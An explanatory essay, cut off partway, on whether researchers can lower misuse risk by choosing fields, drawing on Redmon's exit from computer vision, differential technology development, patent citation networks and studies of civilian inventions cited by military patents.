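# Can researchers choose safer research areas when spillovers between fields are hard to predict?

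## What would make one research field safer than another?

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a piece of research to hurt others. Scientists have worried about it at least since the Manhattan Project. Some respond by leaving fields whose results look easy to turn into weapons or surveillance tools, and entering fields that look harmless or whose purpose is protection. Such a move, called a pivot in the literature on scientific careers, reduces misuse only if fields differ in misuse risk even after counting what other fields later do with their results.

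A computer science student who fears misuse of their work might be choosing a doctoral topic in computer vision, programming languages, theory or AI safety. Computer vision researchers develop software that interprets images. Programming-language researchers design languages and tools that check or prove things about programs. Theorists study mathematically what computers can do and how much time and memory they need. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm. At first sight, these fields seem easy to rank by risk. A program that finds people in holiday photographs can also find them for a secret police force, while it is hard to see how a type system, which catches certain errors in programs, would hurt anyone.

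Joseph Redmon faced roughly this choice. He created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that detects objects in images in real time, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. Its third version handled 30 images a second on one graphics card, according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". By then he was in the university's programming languages and software engineering lab, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020).

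Not all other researchers were persuaded. One thought he should have stayed and used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and some suggested that he work only on medical imaging. The Decoder remarked that his departure would certainly not hold the research back. This remark concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given researcher did not. Another developer, Alexey Bochkovskiy, did release the fourth version, according to the industry guide *YOLOv5*.

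### Direct and indirect hazard

A spillover is the use of one field's results to make progress in another. Sandberg gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*, where telescopes could not be built until clear glass was available. Progress in astronomy therefore depended partly on glassmakers. Because of spillovers, a field's misuse risk has two parts.

Direct hazard is the risk that a field's own results could be misused without any other field building on them. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of virologists who altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic with that strain would need no further discovery from another discipline.

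Indirect hazard is the misuse risk a field adds by helping more dangerous fields advance. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. As Sandberg says, this was a failure of foresight, but it also shows that a paper's apparent harmlessness is weak evidence of how its contents will be used.

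Suppose one field directly causes two units of harm a year and contributes to no other field. A second field causes no direct harm but accounts for a tenth of the progress in a weapons field that causes fifty units a year. The second field adds five units of harm a year through the weapons field, so it is the worse choice.

Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, in *Creative Uses of IT*, report Herbert Lin's argument that information technology does not belong with physics, biology and chemistry as a dual-use technology, because it is general-purpose and not directly harmful in itself. Even if he is right, his argument covers only direct harm. Many other fields pick up general-purpose tools, so computing research could still contribute to harm through them.

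According to the same chapter, harmful applications are difficult to assess in basic research and become easier to assess as a technology matures. So a student who moves from vision to theory will find the hazard harder to see. The hazard may also be smaller, but it is easy to mistake a hazard that is hard to see for a small one. The standard example of someone who failed to foresee a harmful use is the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who knew of no warlike use for number theory and did not foresee that one would emerge.

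Research isn't neutral just because it has no application in view. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) gives the example of chip design. A project on faster chips prioritizes computing power, while a project on greener materials prioritizes the environment, whatever the chips later run. Research sponsors, entrepreneurs, investors, corporate leaders and buyers of the finished systems can each change the effects of such a project, which is one reason indirect hazard is so much harder to estimate than direct hazard.

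### What counts as misuse

"Dual use", the usual term for research with more than one kind of application, has two meanings. In export law it means having both civil and military uses. Nuclear technology is the standard example, since it can supply both electricity and material for bombs. In the life sciences the term means having both beneficial and harmful uses. The H5N1 researchers, for example, justified their work as essential to public health, while critics thought it might endanger public health.

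"Dual use" can mean that a technology has both civil and military uses, or that it can be used for both good and harm, and some technologies fit only one of these meanings. Body armour has civil and military uses and does little harm in either. Software that lets a man track his former wife's phone is harmful but not military. A student who refuses to contribute to armies will therefore rank fields differently from one who wants to minimise harm, though both may say they are avoiding dual-use research.

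The beneficial–harmful meaning of dual use covers everything if read loosely. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That is also a better test for comparing research fields, since almost any field can produce something a determined person could use to hurt someone.

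Misuse also differs from accident. *Security-by-Experiment* distinguishes safety from security by the cause of harm. Safety deals with harm from a design combined with chance events, including human mistakes, while security deals with harm from an adversary who acts strategically. For example, a flu virus leaking from a laboratory is an accident, but a terrorist releasing the same virus is misuse. An adversary looks for weak points and tries again, so a good accident record is little evidence of low misuse risk.

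AI systems could also cause harm by acting on their own against their makers' wishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this "loss of control" and misuse as separate risks. The difference matters to the student considering AI safety because much of that field aims to prevent loss of control. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to act on its own. But it does nothing to stop a user whose instructions are malicious, and it may give that user a better tool. This last effect is a capability externality, an unintended gain in general AI ability that results from safety research.

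### A field, a contribution and a project

People who disagree about which fields are safer are often making different comparisons. They can compare the average result in computer vision with the average result in programming languages. They can also ask what difference one more result from a particular student would make, which economists would call the marginal contribution, or look at a single project and who is likely to use it.

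When people call a field dangerous, they usually mean the average harm of its results, which is the least useful of these measures for choosing a field. A handful of results may account for nearly all of a field's harm, in which case the average describes almost none of its papers. The next result can also matter much less than the average one. Sandberg observes that the first investigations in a new area often yield a lot of knowledge, while later ones need more and more work to find anything new. By that reasoning, another object detector in a crowded field may add very little to people's ability to do harm, and an early result in a small field that is considered safe may add more.

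Replaceability also makes a field's average harm a less reliable guide to how much harm one researcher prevents by leaving. If Bochkovskiy would have built the fourth YOLO whatever Redmon did, Redmon's departure prevented harm only to the extent that it delayed the system or changed its quality. That could be close to nothing even if computer vision is, on average, the most misused field in computing.

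Redmon's later career is an example of choosing by project. He has returned to computer vision, and in introducing his talk *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) describes his work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as AI for environmental and humanitarian groups. He is a co-author of *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that interprets satellite data. Governments and charities are adapting the model to track deforestation, food security and wildfire risk, according to Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026). The software company Voxel51 reports that the licence bars military and extractive-industry use.

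So someone who left a field over misuse later found a project in it that he was willing to do. The licence can keep people who respect it from running the model, but the training techniques are in a public paper that anyone working on military satellite images can read. Choosing a project therefore gives a researcher some control over direct hazard but much less over indirect hazard.

### Differential technology development

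Favouring some lines of research over others for safety's sake is called differential technology development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, in a slightly different form, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival. He argues that bans are weak because some country or company will probably develop any technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. For a few technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence the rate and perhaps the order of development, so Bostrom says they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

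In his biological example, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Whether to promote or delay a piece of work depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether its results help attackers or defenders more. He counted developments that help both equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them first.

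In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even if every important capability will eventually arrive so long as research continues, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. The forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length his response to the objection that delay is pointless if someone will build the technology anyway. He also noticed that scientists use this objection rather selectively. They raise it when a government proposes to cut their funding but almost never when it proposes an increase, though the objection implies that the same work would get done either way.

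*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models part of the timing argument. In the model, a harmful technology becomes harmless at some rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of its use and t is time. The rate stays the same or falls as l grows, because harms are harder to repair once a technology is widespread. Waiting therefore gives society time both to learn whether the technology is dangerous and to work on a remedy.

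Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another one:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture on a coal plant is one; so are the code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
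- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. A vaccine does nothing to a pathogen in a terrorist's freezer, but it makes the pathogen less useful.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does compared with coal.

The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, classes seat belts and crumple zones as defence because, he says, they leave the basic car unchanged, but they could as easily be called modifications of the car. The third kind is perhaps the most interesting for the student, because it suggests looking for a less dangerous way to give people what they wanted from the dangerous field. Defensive research in the broad sense, meaning any research meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, can produce the other two kinds.

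Sandbrink and colleagues say the policy requires people to be able to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and to change the relative timing of technologies. They find both "sometimes viable" and offer the approach as one lens among several, not as a substitute for wider governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps both requirements under a new name.

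According to Sandberg, risks are easiest to anticipate when they follow from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than chemical explosives long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Risks are hardest to anticipate with general-purpose technologies and with effects that pass through several stages. Programming languages and theory fit that description fairly well, so the student would find their risks hard to anticipate.

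An individual has less influence over the timing of a technology than a government does. One student can hardly delay computer vision. But Sandberg points to an asymmetry that favours individuals who build protective technology. Stopping a risky technology takes near-unanimity, because a single developer who misjudges the danger can release it, whereas a protective technology needs only one willing developer or funder. So joining a protective field might do more good than leaving a dangerous one, provided the work really is protective.

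The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen questions that proviso in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), giving examples of technologies that some informed people consider safe and others consider dangerous. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them. Nielsen accepts that some cases, such as aircraft safety, are clear, but these judgments get harder over longer time horizons, which are the ones differential technological development is meant to address.

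In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to pursue vigorously because they would reduce other risks. Concern about surveillance has since been a large part of why Redmon left computer vision, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separately doubts that defence will be good enough in every relevant domain at once, as it would have to be.

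There is also a case for not choosing among fields, because faster science overall may favour defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a small model in which large organisations use the newest science for defence, while the attackers are small organisations that lag T years behind. If science grows at rate g, and s and o are the rates at which it yields safe and offensive capabilities, the ratio of defence to offence is (s/o)(1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, raising growth from 2% to 4% increases (1 + g)^T from about 1.22 to 1.48. The ratio rises by the same proportion even if science produces far more offence than defence. If AI gives small groups access to part of the frontier, the advantage from the lag shrinks, and it disappears when they have access to all of it.

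The model applies better to concerns about terrorists than to concerns about states. A government that uses computer vision to watch its citizens is a large organisation at the frontier, so faster science does not leave it behind. The model also uses a single s and a single o for all of science, but the student needs to know whether the ratio between them differs enough from one field to another to matter.

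### Two opposed claims

On one view, fields differ enough in safety for a researcher to choose between them. Some produce results that people can turn into weapons with little extra work, while others produce almost none. Ideas also pass between fields along routes stable enough for a researcher to see roughly where new work will go. If so, a student can compare fields on both direct and indirect hazard and expect the comparison to hold for a whole career.

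The opposing view is that knowledge spreads so freely between fields that choosing one over another changes little. Someone in a more dangerous field can read about whatever the student proves or builds, and even people with every reason to look for the connection can miss it, as Ufimtsev's censors did.

Even if knowledge moves freely between fields, the choice of field could still matter. For example, every field might help weapons designers, but some might help them twenty times as much as others. To show that the choice doesn't matter, pessimists need to show that fields contribute about equally to dangerous work, or that their contributions shift too unpredictably for anyone to use the differences. Optimists also have a gap to fill, because a real and predictable difference between fields' averages may not hold for the next result one person adds.

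Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute. Papers and patents cite the work they build on, so researchers can use citations to draw up an innovation network, a table of how much each field builds on every other field, and check whether it stays similar from one decade to the next. If dangerous fields keep drawing on the same few sources, a student has some evidence for choosing a safer field. But if those sources change every few years, a field that looks safe at the start of a doctorate may not look safe by the end.

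## How predictable is the flow of knowledge between fields?

A US patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, and the patent office assigns each patent to a field. *Innovation network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) uses this information to measure how much each field of American technology builds on every other. It covers 1.8 million patents with application dates between 1975 and 2004 and at least one inventor in an American metropolitan area.

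### The citation matrix

The patent office's classification has 6 broad categories, 36 subcategories and 484 classes. The three economists made a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each subcategory. The entry in row j and column k is the share of field j's outside citations that go to field k:

m(j→k) = (citations from j to k) / (citations from j to all fields other than j)

Each row adds up to one. Before 1995, for example, patents in "Nuclear & X-rays" drew about a quarter of their outside ideas from "Electrical Measuring & Testing", so that entry is about 0.25. Most citations go to patents in the same field. The economists left these out of their main version because a field's past and future growth can move together for unrelated reasons, such as rising government funding. A second version includes them.

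They then assumed that a field produces new ideas in proportion to the stock of ideas in the fields it draws on. If N_k is the stock of ideas in field k, J is the number of fields and α is a constant, the flow of new ideas in field j is

ΔN_j = α × [m(j→1)N_1 + m(j→2)N_2 + … + m(j→J)N_J]

Most earlier economic models used one of two extreme versions of this matrix. In the first, every entry equals 1/J, so all fields draw on one common pool. The pessimists would then be right, since a new type system would help missile designers as much as a new radar would. The second has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each field draws only on itself. Indirect hazard would then be zero, and the student could choose by direct hazard alone.

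The real matrix lies between these extremes. When the economists repeated the analysis with the finer patent classes, innovation in a class tracked earlier innovation in the ten classes it drew on most, and the relationship weakened beyond those ten. Knowledge also tends to stay near its original field. One year after an invention, 81% of citations to it come from the same broad category, and after ten years 75% do. The share from the same narrow class falls faster, from 62% to 51%.

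So a chemist who retrains as a programmer probably contributes less to chemistry, including chemical weapons. A student choosing between computer vision, programming languages and theory has a harder choice, because all three are parts of computing, and subcategories as broad as "Computers: Peripherals" and "Computers: Communications" don't distinguish between them.

The matrix changes slowly. The economists calculated it separately for 1975–1984, 1985–1994 and 1995–2004. The correlation between entries was above 0.9 for matrices ten years apart and above 0.8 for those twenty years apart, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations between the entries' ranks were also above these levels, so a few very large entries do not explain the result. Twenty years is much longer than a doctorate, and personal computers and the web spread during this period.

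This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that ideas travel along stable routes, at least between broad fields. But with a correlation of 0.8, the earlier entries explain only about two-thirds of the variation in the later ones (0.8² = 0.64). The data also stop in 2004, before neural networks transformed computer vision. And because the comparison uses the same 36 subcategories throughout, it can't show what happens when a new field appears.

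### Forecasting one field's growth from another's

Acemoglu and colleagues also tested whether the old network could predict later patenting. For each pair of fields they measured how often patents in field j cited patents in field k that were one year old, two years old and so on up to ten. They took these rates from the years before 1995 and multiplied them by the number of patents that field k had produced at each age. The sum over all other fields is the expected patenting in field j in year t:

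P̂(j,t) = Σ_k Σ_a CiteFlow(j→k, a) × P(k, t−a), for k ≠ j and a = 1 to 10

Here P(k, t−a) is the number of patents in field k from year t−a, and CiteFlow is the citation rate at age a. The 1997 forecast, for instance, weights 1990 patents by how often seven-year-old patents had been cited in the past.

Their forecasts explained about 55% of the variation in patenting levels across fields and years from 1995 to 2004. Some of that is easy to predict, because large fields tend to stay large. The economists therefore removed each field's average size and each year's overall level, then tested whether patenting in a field was unusually high when the forecast was. On this test, the forecasts explained 14% of the variation. A 10% rise in expected patenting was still associated with a rise of about 8.5% in actual patenting, but that figure fell to 3–4% when they used narrow patent classes.

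The 14% figure is more useful to the student, who needs to know whether extra work in one field leads to extra work in another. It seems to, but most of a field's ups and downs have other causes. The weaker result for narrow classes is also discouraging for someone choosing among neighbouring specialities. The findings also depend on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data, so it isn't clear how well they would hold in an economy without a computing boom.

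Linked fields might also grow together because something else helps both of them. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues compared how well a field's growth could be predicted from upstream fields, which it draws on, and from downstream fields, which draw on it. A shared cause should make both useful predictors, but most of the predictive power came from the upstream fields.

Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, ran a stronger test with more than 36 million patents from around the world. They examined the innovation produced by tax changes that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. A sector's output responded to past innovation in upstream sectors but not in downstream ones. This makes it much more likely that the citation links trace a real flow of knowledge. The innovation network only weakly resembles the network of who buys from whom, so supply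 chains are a poor guide to where ideas go.

Liu and Ma study how a country should divide its researchers among sectors. They score each sector by its "innovation centrality", which is high when other central sectors draw heavily on it. A sector's score is the sum of the scores of the sectors that cite it, each multiplied by the share of the citing sector's citations that go to it. Medical science, computing and semiconductors rank near the top of 131 technology classes. A government that cares about long-term growth should put more researchers into such sectors, while one that cares mainly about the near future should favour sectors whose products consumers want now. They estimate that the best allocation would benefit the United States as much as a permanent rise in consumption of about 8%.

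Someone who fears misuse could reverse this advice and avoid central fields, because their results reach the most places, including places where people do harm. They would look mostly at direct hazard if they were worried about the next five years, but give centrality more weight over the next fifty. However, the centrality score treats all destinations as equally worthwhile, and medical science may be central mainly because other medical fields rely on it. Comparing misuse risk requires weighting each destination by its harm, which a decision model built on such a matrix can do.

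The network also crosses borders. About 70% of the citations in US patents go to other US patents, but in China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half. Working in another country may therefore not keep a student's results away from the government that most concerns them.

### From papers to patents

Academic researchers mostly write papers, and papers are often several steps away from any product. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between papers and patents, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. A paper's distance is the number of citations in the shortest chain connecting it to a patent. The distance is 1 if a patent cites the paper directly, 2 if a patent only cites a later paper that cites it, and so on.

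Among papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a patent. That was more than Jones had expected, according to *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017), his business school's account of the study. Of the patents, 61% led back to a paper. Universities and other non-profit institutions produced nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while companies held most of the patents.

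The 80% figure is weaker support for the pessimists than it sounds, because it counts long chains of citations. Suppose ten papers cite a given paper, ten others cite each of those, and so on. The fourth round alone has 10,000 papers, and a patent needs to cite only one of them to put the original at a distance of 5 or less. The patent's inventor may have used almost nothing from the original paper. A direct citation, at distance 1, is much better evidence that someone used the work, though a patent can also cite a paper merely as background.

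The distance from papers to patents varies a great deal between fields. Mathematics is the most distant, with connected papers averaging 4.97 steps from a patent. In computer science, patents directly cite 42% of connected papers. Moving from computer science to mathematics therefore usually puts more steps between a researcher and a product. But the 42% is an average for the whole discipline, so it doesn't help a student choose between vision and theory within computer science.

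Research takes longer to reach a patent when the link between them is less direct. Patents came about six or seven years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links typically took up to about 20 years. Madhusoodanan reports that Jones calls this relatively quick. Twenty years isn't very reassuring for someone who wants to avoid contributing to harm in their lifetime, since a doctoral student who publishes at 27 would be 47 when the patent appeared.

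Researchers who stay far from applications may also have less scientific influence. Papers that patents cited directly were four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their own scientific field. This doesn't prove that usefulness makes science better, since inventors are also more likely to find a famous paper. But work that is both influential and remote from technology is uncommon.

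### What citations leave out

Citations are an imperfect record of influence. Patent examiners and lawyers add references that the inventor may never have read, while inventors use much knowledge they don't cite. An engineer who writes control software for a drone seldom cites the papers behind the programming language, and theorems are rarely cited once they are in standard textbooks. Fields that supply tools and basic methods will therefore look more isolated than they are. This is a problem because programming languages and mathematics are two of the fields that look safest.

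The citation matrix and the distances both omit secret work. If a weapons laboratory files no public patent, they don't show the open research it used. Public databases are least likely to contain citations from readers like the American designers who used Ufimtsev's radar work.

Even a perfect record of citations would forecast only the amount of innovation. A student could use the network to predict that patenting in "Nuclear & X-rays" is about to grow, but not whether the new patents will cover cancer treatment or warheads. To count flows from civilian to military work, researchers first have to label the patents at each end as civilian or military.

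The stable matrix is better evidence about harms that accumulate steadily, such as those from surveillance technology, than about a single discovery that lets someone start a pandemic. One disastrous invention among 1.8 million patents would barely change any correlation in the study. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe what they measured as "normal or regular" science and leave open whether large leaps follow the same routes.

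### Whether spillovers are shrinking

The choice of field should matter more if knowledge now travels less far than it used to, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the claims in more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023, and found that inventions have become steadily less alike.

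Patent disputes support the same conclusion. When two inventors independently claimed the same invention, the patent office recorded an "interference", as in the dispute between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray over the telephone. In the nineteenth century there was as many as one interference for every twenty patents issued, and the rate has since fallen by about 98%.

Ganguli and colleagues propose that inventors move further from their competitors because they need bigger markets to cover the rising cost of reaching the frontier of knowledge, which now takes longer training and larger teams. In their model, a user whose needs lie at distance h from an invention gains Q − τh from it, where Q is the invention's quality and τ is the cost of adapting it per unit of distance. Neighbouring inventors learn less from each other as the gap d between them grows. Spillovers between them are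 proportional to 1 − d/λ, where λ is the distance at which spillovers stop. Ganguli and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity to this spreading out.

The evidence that inventions are becoming less alike is stronger than the evidence that spillovers are weakening, but it depends on how patent texts are compared. An older method based on word frequencies, applied to the same patents, shows inventions becoming more alike by about as much as the method Ganguli and colleagues prefer shows them becoming less alike. They sensibly chose between the methods by checking them against known interference cases, human judgments and patent classes.

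The weakening of spillovers comes largely from the model. The estimates of research returns cited in support changed little between 1985 and 2015. The return to society fell from 0.64 to 0.61, and the return to the firm itself rose from 0.15 to 0.18.

The fall in interferences also means that an inventor who leaves a field may delay a particular invention by more than they once would have. In Bell's time, a rival might have been about to file the same patent, but that is now much less common. It is hard to say how much longer the delay would be, because a rival can invent something that does the same job without matching the patent.

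The spread of ideas within science has also narrowed. *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) identified new concepts in biomedical papers and measured how much the papers that adopted each concept differed from those that introduced it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than concepts from 1980. Papers as a whole had not become more alike, so growing similarity between papers does not explain the decline.

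Berkes and Gaetani think specialised language is one barrier to the flow of knowledge between fields. As a field builds up knowledge, its researchers write more technically for each other, and outsiders find it harder to see what they could use. Concepts introduced in plainer language have spread further. A researcher's influence on other fields therefore depends partly on how they write. The clear writing that most universities encourage also helps readers with bad intentions.

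Relying on this barrier would be risky. Berkes and Gaetani begin with ideas that did cross between fields. X-ray crystallography went from physics to biology and helped reveal the structure of DNA, and the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from electrical engineering, made magnetic resonance imaging possible. Crossings like these could become rarer and still account for most of the good or harm from spillovers. Ganguli and colleagues also say AI could lower τ, the cost of adapting an idea. An invention would then be more useful to people working far from its inventor. Their patent data end in 2023, too early to show much of that effect.

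### Forecasting new links between topics

A student can use a stable network to see where ideas have usually gone, but new connections between fields would still surprise them. Several groups have trained machine-learning systems to forecast these new connections. They usually build a network of research topics, linking two topics when they appear in the same paper. They then hide the most recent years and have the system predict which unlinked pairs will become linked.

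*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts which pairs of topics in quantum computing will become connected. At every horizon from one to five years, its system had about a 95% chance of ranking a pair that did connect above a pair that didn't (an AUC of about 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful predictors were simple, such as how many neighbours two topics already share and how well connected each is. The system did about as well in robotics, advanced materials and brain implants.

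In each case, though, the researchers trained and tested the system within a single domain, while a student worried about spillovers wants to know about links from their own domain to a distant and more dangerous one. Maillart and colleagues also say that they forecast the joining of two topics, which is a precondition for breakthroughs, and not the breakthroughs themselves. Their estimates of how strong a link would become were typically off by 57% after one year and 82% after five.

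Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *FOS*, tried to forecast links across disciplines. Their data cover 65,027 fields of study, of which they tested 3,238 in art and business. The best system reached an AUC of 0.93 at distinguishing real links from random pairs of fields. This test is easy because most random pairs are unrelated, and a program that only memorized past links scored 0.84.

Scores fell on harder tests. When the false pairs had appeared together before, the best system scored 0.64 and the program that only memorized past links did worse than guessing. The best score on a third test, of intermediate difficulty, was 0.77. Only about 11% of the links in the test years were completely new, and a student trying to avoid an unexpected misuse would most need to foresee those links.

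Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. One forecast that came true in 2025 was a link between market intelligence and "capital (architecture)", the top part of a column. One paper that fulfilled it was about mergers in the US capital market, and another was about hotels in a "National Capital Region". A link between "fake news" and "studio" came from a paper that used a program called Label Studio. The system had forecast how a database would label papers rather than how ideas would move.

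Newer work tries to forecast more than whether two topics will appear in the same paper. *SCoR* (2026) points out that this can happen merely because researchers are paying attention to both, so it also tries to forecast how the topics will be related, such as whether one method will use, replace or contradict another. Its data come from computer vision papers published between 2017 and 2026, and contain 7.45 million pairs of topics that appear together but only about 615,000 stated relations. In *Bridging Concepts*, Yoon, Hwang and Baek (2026) use papers from three computer science conferences to try to identify unconnected pairs of topics that will have a high impact once someone connects them. Forecasting misuse would also require predicting what kind of impact the connection will have.

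Researchers can forecast whether a topic will grow more easily than what it will connect to. In *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026), a system given only earlier papers correctly predicted the direction of a topic's growth in 22 of 24 trials two years ahead, and in 83% of trials five years ahead. Predicting links required a separately trained part of the system, because a topic's own history is little help in predicting which other topic it will join.

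Most of these forecasts also extend no more than five years ahead. That covers a doctorate, but the indirect links that Ahmadpoor and Jones traced from papers to patents could take 20 years.

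## How often does civilian research end up in weapons or surveillance?

*Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU* (Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato, 2020), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorted patents for about 10 million inventions from 2002 to 2015 into civilian and military ones. It found that later military patents cited only 1.4% of the civilian patents. Studies of computer vision give far higher figures for surveillance, mostly because they count different things.

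### Civilian inventions in military patents

Caviggioli and colleagues counted patent families, each of which groups the patents that protect one invention in different countries. Their data come from the patent offices of Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Russia, Israel and India, but not China. They labelled a family military if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It carried a military classification code, such as those for weapons and ammunition.
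- Its owner earned at least half its revenue from arms.
- Its text contained a military keyword, such as "missile", "warfare" or "landmine".

They checked the keywords against patents and dropped misleading ones such as "gun", which also picked up tools for painting and gluing. They counted 85,034 patent families as military, or 0.9% of the total. About 45% of these qualified only because of who owned them, so some may have little to do with weapons.

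A civilian invention counted as having a military use if at least one military patent cited it. For example, a patent on a bullet-proof tyre cites an earlier one on a hollow foam tyre, and a patent on a target seeker cites one on taking measurements while drilling, a use that the drilling engineers could hardly have predicted.

About 41% of the civilian inventions had no citations. Among the rest, about 2.4% had a military citation. The rate was also higher, at 3.4%, for inventions owned by companies that sell some arms but earn most of their money elsewhere. Adding their inventions to the civilian group raises the overall rate to 1.5%. The rates by field use this larger group.

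| Field | Share of non-military inventions that military patents cite |
|---|---|
| Micro-structural and nano-technology | 5.2% |
| Telecommunications | 3.6% |
| Basic communication processes | 3.6% |
| Computer technology | about 2.8% (estimate) |
| All fields | 1.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.8% |
| Organic fine chemistry | 0.8% |
| Food chemistry | 0.3% |

Computer technology had 33,102 inventions with a military citation, more than any other field. The study's other figures imply that the field has roughly 1.2 million non-military inventions, which gives a rate of about 2.8%. The estimate is rough, partly because one invention can belong to several fields.

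The rate varies about as much between countries as between fields. Military patents cited 4.7% of American civilian inventions, compared with 1.9% of French, 1.2% of German, 0.6% of Japanese and 0.3% of Russian ones. Part of the gap comes from patenting habits. For instance, Japanese applicants tend to spread their claims over more patents, which lowers the rate per patent. The United States also produced 43% of the military inventions in the data, and shared language and procedures make it easier for inventors to cite patents from their own country.

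Civilian inventions are often put to military use abroad. For most countries, military patents that cite the country's civilian inventions are more likely to be foreign than civilian patents that cite them. The exceptions are the United States, France and Russia.

The employer seems to matter too. Military patents cited 10.5% of Motorola's inventions and 9.6% of Boeing's, while the rates for IBM, Samsung and Microsoft were between 1.5% and 5.5%. Military use of a telecommunications engineer's work might therefore depend more on which company they choose than on whether they work in telecommunications or computing.

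### The same flow from the military side

Military inventors depend heavily on civilian work, even though the 1.4% figure makes military use look rare. Caviggioli and colleagues also found that about 83% of citations in military patents went to civilian technology in 2009–2015, down from about 86% in 2002–2008. For this calculation they identified military patents by classification code alone, so a radar patent owned by an arms company could count as civilian. The true civilian share is probably lower, but unless it is far lower, military inventors still depend heavily on civilian work.

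Both figures can be right because civilian inventions outnumber military ones by more than a hundred to one, so weapons designers can take most of their ideas from civilian research and still use only a tiny part of it. The 1.4% figure is the better starting point for researchers asking whether their next invention will end up in a weapon, while the 83% figure is more relevant to whether the arms industry could manage without civilian research.

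*Guns and butter* (Wang, 2025) also starts from the military side, with all 116,097 active defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022. Wang traced both the civilian patents they cite and the later patents that cite them. The measure, which Wang calls noisy, covers only links between organisations in the same country, but it includes China, which the Joint Research Centre study left out.

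Wang concludes that China can produce knowledge flows on a large scale but does so inefficiently. The American defence sector is better at drawing on its country's civilian technology, and Wang expects that advantage to last if current trends continue. Similarly, in the Joint Research Centre study, the United States stood out for turning civilian inventions into military ones at home. But because Wang began with defence patents, a civilian researcher can't use the results to estimate how likely their work is to have a military use. Wang also left out flows between countries, which matter a good deal to researchers outside the United States.

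It is less clear whether military use of civilian research is growing. Baldwin (2024) writes in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, a report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, that armed forces increasingly depend on technology that companies first developed for commercial markets. Yet Caviggioli and colleagues found a slight decline in the share of non-military inventions that military patents cited within five years, from 1.6% for inventions from 2002 to 1.3% for those from 2009.

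These two claims are compatible. An army can strap a grenade to a commercial drone without a new patent, so patent counts miss this kind of use. Caviggioli and colleagues suggest that arms companies may also have brought civilian expertise in-house, which would give them less reason to cite outsiders. Their data end in 2009, before most of today's military AI existed.

### AI and weapons patents in Europe

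Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, looked for a flow from AI to weapons. They collected 5,365 patents from European Union countries, dated January 2008 to June 2018, in one patent class for AI methods and two for weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of these cited other patents, and none of their 2,438 citations connected AI with weapons.

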